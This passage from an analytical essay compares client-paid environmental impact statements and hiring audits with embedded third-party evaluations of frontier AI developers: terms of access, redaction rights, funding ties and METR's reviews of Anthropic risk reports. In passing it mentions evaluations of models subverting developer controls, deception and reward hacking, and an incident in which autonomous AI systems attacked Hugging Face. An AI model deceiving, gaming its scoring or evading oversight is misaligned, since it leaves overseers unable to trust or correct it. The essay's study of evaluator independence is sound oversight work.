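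Much the same team then looked at other countries in *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed 68 statements from seven jurisdictions. The statements reported a median of two significant impacts per project. In 19% of the statements, the writers judged significance both before and after mitigation. They proposed mitigation for 447 significant impacts in these statements, and judged that it would make 425 of them no longer significant. None of the 68 statements assessed both how well the mitigation would work and how uncertain that was.

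Some of the statements also covered too short a period. Nine concerned mines that might leak acid into nearby water. Such leaks can last for decades or centuries, but the analysis in most of the nine ended no later than four years after the mine closed, and only one covered a period in line with the research.

AI developers make a similar argument when they say a model has a dangerous capability but that safeguards make the risk acceptable. If the assessor assumes that the safeguards work, testing the capability carefully adds little support for the conclusion.

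Judging significance seems to be difficult elsewhere too. *An evaluation of air quality impact prediction performance*, a study of Indian statements written by consultants, found that judging significance was the weakest stage overall. Poor work is not necessarily biased, though, and Singh and colleagues could not tell from their data whether the writers had dismissed serious harms or the projects were fairly benign.

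### What consultants say about their clients

Consultants describe pressure from clients. Current and former consultants interviewed by The Narwhal, a Canadian news site, repeatedly said that strict rules on scientific integrity would help professionals resist pressure to alter their recommendations. *Our Biggest Challenge as Consultants*, from the Myanmar Centre for Responsible Business, describes a workshop in Myanmar where local consultants said their biggest problem was companies' refusal to admit that projects could do harm.

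The pressure can also come from the consultancy's business model. *Challenges to EIA consultants whilst dealing with stakeholders in Punjab, Pakistan* found, through interviews and observation, that consultants tended to compromise on quality to keep their firms profitable. Cutting corners to save money does not necessarily favour the client, but a short wildlife survey will probably miss some of the species that a project would harm.

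For *The commercial determinants of social impact assessment in the global mining industry*, Bainton and Kung (2026) interviewed practitioners and regulators about studies of how mines affect communities. They argue that commercial arrangements influence every phase of these studies, from commissioning and the consultant's proposal to the fieldwork and the use of the results. They also describe mining companies and consultants as dependent on each other.

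These accounts make it hard to believe that client pressure is rare, but they don't show how often consultants give in or how far their conclusions shift. Consultants with a grievance may also be more willing to talk to a reporter or researcher than those who get on well with their clients.

### Could something other than bias explain the results?

A plausible innocent explanation for the low number of significant impacts is that developers abandon their worst projects early or change their plans before anyone writes the statement. If a developer has already moved a road away from a wetland, the writers would be right to find no significant harm to the wetland.

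Culhane found many vague predictions in federal agencies' statements, so predictions can be vague even when no developer is paying for them. A vague prediction is easier to write and harder to prove wrong, whoever pays for it. Weak methods and reliance on professional judgement can also produce poor statements without pressure from a client, although they leave more room for bias if there is pressure.

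Other problems could hide bias. If regulators impose stricter conditions after reading a statement, the project may do less harm than the original plan would have, which makes an optimistic prediction look accurate. Researchers can also only audit projects with records, and well-run projects may keep better records, so audits may overrepresent them. A good audit result is therefore weak evidence that the original statement was unbiased.

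A better test would compare statements on similar projects where different parties chose and paid the writers. The sample from seven jurisdictions allows a very rough version of this test, because in California a public agency is legally responsible for the statement. The number of significant impacts in Californian statements did not clearly differ from the overall median. But the sample included only ten of these statements, and Californian agencies can accept a draft from the applicant's own consultant.

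The evidence of bias is much weaker for impact statements than for credit ratings. Studies of credit ratings have compared S&P's ratings before and after it began charging issuers, and ratings of large clients with those of small ones, but the research on impact statements has no good equivalent. A randomised experiment in Gujarat did change who chose and paid assessors, but they were auditing pollution from existing factories rather than writing impact statements.

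The studies show that experts have a lot of discretion in judging whether an impact is significant, and that those in the British Columbia sample used it in the developer's favour whenever a project exceeded a threshold. Being hired by the developer plausibly contributed to this, especially given the experiments on auditors and forensic experts, but nobody has shown it directly.

### Who may write a US impact statement?

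The United States used to bar applicants from preparing full impact statements themselves. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that oversees NEPA, issued regulations requiring an agency, or a contractor chosen by an agency, to prepare the statement. The contractor had to declare that it had no financial or other interest in the project's outcome. Applicants could still prepare environmental assessments, the shorter documents that agencies use to decide whether a full statement is needed.

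The declaration covered an interest in the project, but a contractor could still hope for other work from the applicant. For the proposed Keystone XL oil pipeline, the State Department used Cardno Entrix, a consultancy that had previously worked for the developer, TransCanada. The department's inspector general reported in 2012 that TransCanada had not improperly influenced the choice of contractor, but recommended better screening for conflicts of interest.

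In 2020 the Council changed the regulations to let applicants and their contractors prepare full statements under an agency's direction. They had to disclose any interest in the outcome, but having one no longer disqualified them. In 2023 Congress went further and amended NEPA to require agencies to set up procedures for project sponsors to prepare their own statements under agency supervision. The agency must still evaluate the statement independently and take responsibility for its contents. When UBC interviewed Lerner in 2018, she said US assessments had to come from people at arm's length from the developer, which is no longer true.

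The Council withdrew all its NEPA regulations in April 2025, after an order from President Trump. The 2023 law still lets sponsors write their own statements. But the Council's government-wide disclosure rule is gone, and conflict-of-interest requirements now depend largely on each agency's procedures.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what an impact statement should cover. Opponents of a project will therefore find it harder to challenge a narrow statement in court, so finding what the sponsor's consultant left out will depend more on the supervising agency's staff and expertise.

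The new rules could eventually help researchers measure the effect of letting sponsors write their own statements, because sponsors will write some statements and agencies' own staff or contractors will write others. Researchers would have to allow for differences between the projects, and someone would have to monitor what the projects actually do.

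## Who pays for AI risk assessments, and on what terms?

AI developers choose their own assessors but don't always pay them. In September 2026 Anthropic hired Accenture as an assessor working inside the company, and in October it gave similar access to METR, which takes no fee. OpenAI followed in November with four pilots, at least two of them unpaid.

### Anthropic and Accenture

The Accenture engagement is the closest of these to a company audit, because the developer, Anthropic, pays a large professional firm to examine it. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. It will attack models to find their weaknesses, test safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. These planned investments don't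 show how much Accenture will earn in fees.

Accenture is also a customer of Anthropic and, according to Stanciuc, the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code. It earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Because Accenture relies on Claude, it has good reason to want to know about its dangers. But a damaging public report could embarrass Accenture in front of clients who use Anthropic's products and harm its relationship with Anthropic.

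Anthropic's independence test requires that an assessor not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees. It is less clear whether Accenture's use of Claude Code counts as operational dependence, since it could switch to a competitor's tool with some effort.

Anthropic acknowledged the problem with the fee when it announced the deal. It said there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc reports that it also said the money should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because neither source exists yet.

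### Anthropic and METR

Donors provide most of METR's income, and METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It does accept "significant free tokens", which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Tokens are the units of text in which developers measure and sell the use of their models. In a hostile critique, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are hard to distinguish from cash.

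The tokens benefit METR, but it could probably pay for many of them itself, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It can't buy access to unreleased models and internal records on the open market, so that access probably gives Anthropic more influence than the tokens do.

METR's largest published study of Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR staff did not have unrestricted access to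 internal systems or unreleased models.

Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published study. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. The same terms applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR read a private version of the risk report. The redaction right is very broad because nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. METR can tell readers that evidence is missing, but they still can't check the conclusion, and Anthropic did remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

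Anthropic may also have narrowed the study after it began. A Korean summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), reports that the contract included a check on how Anthropic divided its computing power, which Anthropic dropped partway through. If this second-hand account is right, it is a clear case of a client controlling an assessment's scope, whatever its reason.

On 15 October, two weeks before the study ended, Anthropic announced "employee-like" access for a METR team. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but EconoTimes notes that the company can require some redactions. METR can therefore publish a conclusion Anthropic dislikes, but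 redactions might remove the evidence needed to persuade a sceptic.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model exploits its scoring instead of doing the task. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

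OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can refuse requests for more access, though Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish its findings about such models, even if they are serious. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but belongs to the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

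According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether OpenAI would notice. Under the publication terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

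METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which would make Goodfire closer to a consultant than an auditor.

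These terms are more open than the ones OpenAI published a year earlier, because Apollo and Transluce can now freely tell readers what restrictions they worked under. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, in cash or free use of its models, and said that no payment depended on the results. But under its contract excerpts, the terms of the agreement were confidential, so an assessor could not freely disclose its restrictions.

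The table compares the six engagements. "Not disclosed" means the assessor's account of the terms omits the point. A dash means the point is unconfirmed, though not necessarily secret.

| Term | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the assessor | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
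| Fee or other benefit | Anthropic pays; amount – | No fee; tokens, equipment, workspace | Tools and computing; fee – | – | No fee, under METR's general policy | No fee; computing, devices, workspace |
| Scope | Models, alignment, safeguards | Pace of AI research; risk reports | Subversion by models and its detection | Monitoring and debugging of training | One training run; second study of monitoring planned | OpenAI's alignment tests |
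| Length | – | 11 weeks for the study of AI research; embedded team – | Four months | – | – | Six weeks; follow-up intended in early 2027 |
| Access to systems | Comparable to an employee's | "Employee-like" since October | Selected models, training data, monitoring records | Model internals | Model versions and records from one run | A handful of models; selected tests and records |
| Access to staff | Can speak to employees | About 15 interviews for the study | Pre-approved staff; others through OpenAI | – | – | Not disclosed |
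| Redaction or veto | Details unsettled in September | Redaction of non-public information; no veto | Redaction of confidential information; limits on using staff remarks | – | – | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Right to describe limits | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Conflict rules | Anthropic's independence test | Anthropic's test; METR's own policy | OpenAI's disclosure and cooling-off rules | OpenAI's disclosure and cooling-off rules | OpenAI's rules; METR's own policy | OpenAI's rules; OpenAI screens staff |
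| Who can end it | – | – | – | – | – | Not disclosed |
| Main sources | Anthropic, Stanciuc | METR, Anthropic | Apollo Research, Mowshowitz | Mowshowitz | Mowshowitz, METR | Transluce |

The power to end an engagement may be the most important term, and it is the hardest to find. Gyges argues that Anthropic can simply remove METR if METR doesn't "play nice".

### The promise of employee-like access

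In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. In the passage Gyges quotes, the evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. OpenAI was then under pressure because its autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

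In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. OpenAI's November terms fall well short of that. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo accepted much less than it had called for seven weeks earlier. Accepting may have been sensible, since a limited pilot can still find problems and might lead to better access, but it also suggests that OpenAI had the stronger bargaining position.

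Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a safety complaint may not want OpenAI to know about that conversation.

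OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can follow a process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

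The lack of standards doesn't explain why the pilots fall short of the promise, because Altman had already named employees' level of access as the standard. It is still a good reason to start with a pilot, and a company has legitimate reasons to keep outsiders away from private messages. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its commitments under the White House accord, in which developers pledged to work with outside evaluators, but not Altman's promise. He still welcomes the pilots and considers the assessors credible.

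Anthropic is closer to keeping its promise, at least in what it has announced. METR's study is a poor test of that promise, because most of the work was done before METR had employee-like access. Gyges' stronger objection is to the comparison with banking. A bank supervisor works for the government and the bank can't opt out, whereas METR has no legal authority over Anthropic and would have none even with complete access.

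### Ties other than fees

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, has ties to both OpenAI and its main competitor, Anthropic. Anthropic became a part-owner by investing when Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, but Goodfire turned it down. As a shareholder, Anthropic might like to see Goodfire criticise OpenAI, but Goodfire has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if it might one day sell itself to the company. Neither tie proves that Goodfire's judgement is biased, and its refusal of such a large offer suggests that it values working independently.

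Staff moves and personal ties also link developers and assessors. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. She also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined the board after the investigation had finished. METR has disclosed, in a passage quoted by Gyges, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

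AI companies and safety officials reasonably reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked for a developer are well suited to evaluating its models. Someone who has trained a frontier model will know where to look for problems, but may also find former colleagues' explanations easier to believe. This could lead to advocacy bias, and the experiments on auditors and forensic experts suggest that much weaker ties can shift a professional's judgement.

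The ties through donors are less direct. Gyges traces one through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR later separated. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR appears to have mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient, but it received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient meant the money for METR but concedes he can't prove it. METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

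Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, mapped similar links across the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard that Transluce will use to document its working conditions. He found that investors in AI companies also fund charities that fund the assessors, and that staff move between all three. He compares this to an environmental assessor funded by a charity whose donors own shares in oil companies. The map shows these connections, but not whether any donor influenced a report.

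These donors could push an assessor in either direction. Someone with a stake in Anthropic gains if its models look safe, but many people who fund AI safety work do so because they think AI is dangerous, and might prefer an alarming report. The ties may harm trust more than accuracy. The test in METR's own conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. I think many outsiders would trust it materially less because of some of these ties.

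Some assessors also have links to one another. A METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. If assessors share training, funders and friends, they may also share blind spots, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

The best evidence that unpaid assessors depend on access comes from METR, whose *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the design of the exercise and some of its judgement calls. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

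Leaving out weak claims is normal practice, and METR stands by its conclusions. The omissions would bias the report only if METR was less careful with flattering claims than with critical ones. A more worrying term let any company withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked what METR found and left. This is the hidden-purchase problem from credit ratings, even though nobody paid METR a fee. The companies did not have the right to approve the final report, and METR describes this as an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

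METR also works with the same companies repeatedly. It published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and its staff tested the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Repeated work helps an assessor understand how a company operates, but it also gives both sides more to lose if they fall out.

### The case for company payment

A developer can hire an assessor without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic named Accenture in the same month that Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators. Curi reported a general view that Washington was unlikely to act quickly, so a developer that waited for a public funding system might release several more models before embedded evaluators from outside the company had examined them.

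Money from AI companies can also pay for more assessors. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and six of them are on the team at Anthropic. Sending six people to each of six developers would take 36, about its entire staff. Anthropic can afford to invest $200 million a year, which could train far more assessors than METR now employs.

Assessors also work closely with developers because they need their expertise. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes an early audit by the Alignment Research Center that needed full-time scientific and engineering help from Anthropic. Most of the people who knew how to draw out a model's full abilities worked at AI companies, and Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Closer cooperation might therefore have made the audit's findings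 less favourable to Anthropic.

Developers also hold information they can't safely publish. Anthropic says some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and has them publish reasoned conclusions. This is a good argument for private access under contract, but like the argument from expertise, it doesn't show that the developer has to pay the assessor. METR and Transluce accept confidentiality limits without being paid, and a developer's engineers can help an assessor regardless of who pays the assessor's staff.

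Other funding does exist, although Anthropic is right that there is no settled system for funding assessments. METR's $71 million is a lot for an organisation of its size, though donors may pay it over several years. The UK's AI Security Institute also supports METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance. These sources can fund a few specialist teams, but they are much smaller than what Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest.

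Relying on donations would also limit who could do assessments. Philanthropists have mostly backed organisations that already share their concerns about AI, and some White House officials and AI executives distrust those organisations for being too close to the top AI companies. Consultancies and new firms without donors need another source of income. Until a government or an industry pool provides it, banning developers' fees would leave most assessments to the organisations whose donors Gyges and Bak-Coleman object to.

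## Do commissioned AI assessments in fact lean towards the developer?

A developer's ties to its assessors are a reason to expect assessments to favour the developer, but they don't show that assessments do. The best test would be to compare the conclusions of assessors that developers chose with those of assigned assessors, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for frontier AI.

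Outsiders can sometimes find weaker evidence by comparing what a developer published with what it told an assessor in private. Cases where an assessor publishes a conclusion the developer dislikes, or where a client withholds a report it commissioned, are also informative. Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic and METR, which have disclosed an unusual amount about their dealings. METR takes no fee, so these cases are a better test of the influence of access and personal ties than of money.

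### METR's criticism of a staff survey

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports that estimate how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In its February 2026 report, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing one by automating research and development. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

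METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but considered the evidence inadequate. It pointed out that the lowest answer in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have put the chance at 40% and Anthropic would still have counted them as thinking the model fell short. The survey also asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged staff towards reassuring answers.

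Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. Following up only the worrying answers tends to make the reported risk lower, because it catches people who overstated the risk by mistake but not those who understated it. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR called the published claim inaccurate.

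METR's own 2025 randomised trial gave it reason to distrust such surveys. Experienced programmers in the trial thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of outside evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating research in a dangerous field. METR said it would probably have asked for much more information without this evidence. It didn't give any of the faults its most serious grade, which it reserves for faults that would make it reject the main conclusion.

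Anthropic could have vetoed this review, but it allowed publication without redactions. It had also let METR announce that a review was under way, so a missing review would have looked suspicious, just as a missing rating does when investors know the issuer bought one. METR (2026) published two versions and recommended that readers use the one that did not allow for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. An assessor catering to Anthropic would probably have recommended the other, milder version.

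### Anthropic's public and private wording

In its next report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported another unflattering disclosure from the same document. Anthropic was willing to publish some bad news about itself, but outsiders can't tell what it left out.

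Anthropic and METR disagreed about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this, which SiliconANGLE quotes as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and said it was less confident than before that it was below the threshold.

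Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

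The public wording was accurate if Anthropic's central estimate was right. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe a speedup of 1.3 or 1.97, and only the second is close to the threshold. Anthropic knew which was nearer the truth and didn't tell its readers. This is a small but clear example of a developer describing a risk more favourably in public than in private. However, the developer chose the wording itself, and the public knows about the difference because an outside assessor read both versions.

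In its review of this part of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible, because an early warning is only useful if it comes before the danger is serious.

Anthropic also sets the threshold, and a developer that does this can influence the verdict even when an independent assessor applies the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes recent changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the changes. METR had objected in the spring that ruling out full automation was not enough, since AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction, and a threshold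 based on the pace of progress addresses that objection.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), a different team at METR, reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. They describe their work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic again had a veto but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions after Anthropic read their draft, so it doesn't seem to have censored the review. But reviewers who rely on the developer's account will probably miss much of what the developer left out of it.

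### METR's November assessment

On 5 November METR published the results of its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Anthropic had shown it internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa reports that this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

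Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised it. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Lorica cautions that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the findings may not apply to more complex work.

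The width of that range shows how much discretion METR had. An assessor that wanted to help Anthropic stay below its threshold could have emphasised the 1.4 and called the acceleration modest, but METR chose a figure near the middle of the range.

A doubled pace still doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, so if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. Anthropic would be below the threshold if only the speedup caused by AI counts, but would have reached it if the overall pace counts. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it looks as though Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

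Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Redactions had mattered much less in METR's earlier report on four developers, where METR said it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions.

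Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help its competitors, which could make AI more dangerous and lose Anthropic business. But the redactions may also have favoured Anthropic. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He thinks METR implied that the full case is stronger than the published one. If he is right, the redactions made an alarming conclusion easier to dismiss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not convince a sceptic either.

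### How much does an unwelcome conclusion prove?

The simplest charge against an assessor is capture, meaning it publishes whatever the developer wants. A conclusion unwelcome to the developer is evidence against this. Suppose a reader initially thinks METR is equally likely to be captured or independent, and that a captured assessor would publish a conclusion like November's 10% of the time and an independent one 50% of the time. After seeing the conclusion, the reader should put the probability of capture at 10/60, or about 17%.

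But Anthropic may not have minded the conclusion much. Its chief executive had named the speedup as his first concern in September, when he called on the industry to slow down, and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. News that Anthropic's models are unusually good at research could also impress investors. If a captured assessor would have published the conclusion 40% of the time, the probability of capture falls only to 40/90, or about 44%. METR's criticism of the staff survey and its doubts about the threshold are better evidence of independence, because they challenged claims that Anthropic had published.

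METR accepted Anthropic's overall estimate of the risk in both of its 2026 reviews of automated R&D, and disagreed only about the evidence or the threshold. This may mean that Anthropic was right or that METR relied on Anthropic's analysis. The same two explanations are possible in British Columbia, where regulators nearly always accepted developers' impact statements.

Even an independent assessor can judge only what the developer lets it examine. Anthropic chose METR, decided which requests to grant and removed evidence before publication. It could do all this without changing anyone's mind at METR. The available assessments also cover only developers that agreed to be assessed, and a developer with more to hide might have refused.

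### Do developers act on bad findings?

A developer has little reason to influence an assessment if it can ignore the result. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examined how often companies respond to outside findings. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

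The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might count as a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

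The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing. The researchers counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific change, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that fixed the problem quietly would count as not responding, and companies sometimes have a good reason to do that, since describing a fix can reveal the weakness to attackers. The figure is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders can't verify companies' responses than that companies don't respond.

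The study also does not measure whether commissioned assessments lean towards the developer, because it includes many evaluations that no developer commissioned. Researchers could use the same reports to compare how often commissioned and uncommissioned evaluations produce adverse findings. But academics can choose to test models they expect to fail, and may find a failure easier to publish than a pass, so researchers would have to account for both.

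If companies can usually ignore bad findings, today's assessments may also be a poor guide to what will happen once governments rely on them. Like insurers that buy private ratings, developers would then have more to gain from a lenient assessor.

### Hiring audits in New York City

The closest example of legally required AI audits comes from New York City. Since July 2023, the city has required employers to get a yearly independent audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool picks 30% of women and 50% of men, women's impact ratio is 0.6. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination.

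In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found published audits for 18 employers (about 5%) and, for 13, the notices that job applicants are supposed to see. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

The tools in those audits may have been fair. But auditors have told researchers that some clients paid for an audit and then withheld the results. An employer with a bad ratio has a reason to do this, since a rejected applicant could use the figure in a discrimination case. If enough employers withhold bad results, the published audits will look good even if every auditor calculates the ratios correctly.

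The law leaves employers to judge whether their tool is covered, so readers can't assume that an employer with no published audit is hiding a poor result. The employer may use no such tool, or may think its tool is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit doesn't show that the employer broke the law. Investors face the same difficulty when they don't know whether an issuer bought a second rating.

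Weak enforcement made withholding less risky. A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforced the law, relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. The department found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

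Auditors have much less room for judgement when calculating impact ratios than when assessing frontier AI risks, so the New York audits provide little evidence about catering or advocacy bias. They provide better evidence that clients withhold bad results when the law lets them decide whether they have to publish.

### Too close to developers, or too eager to find danger?

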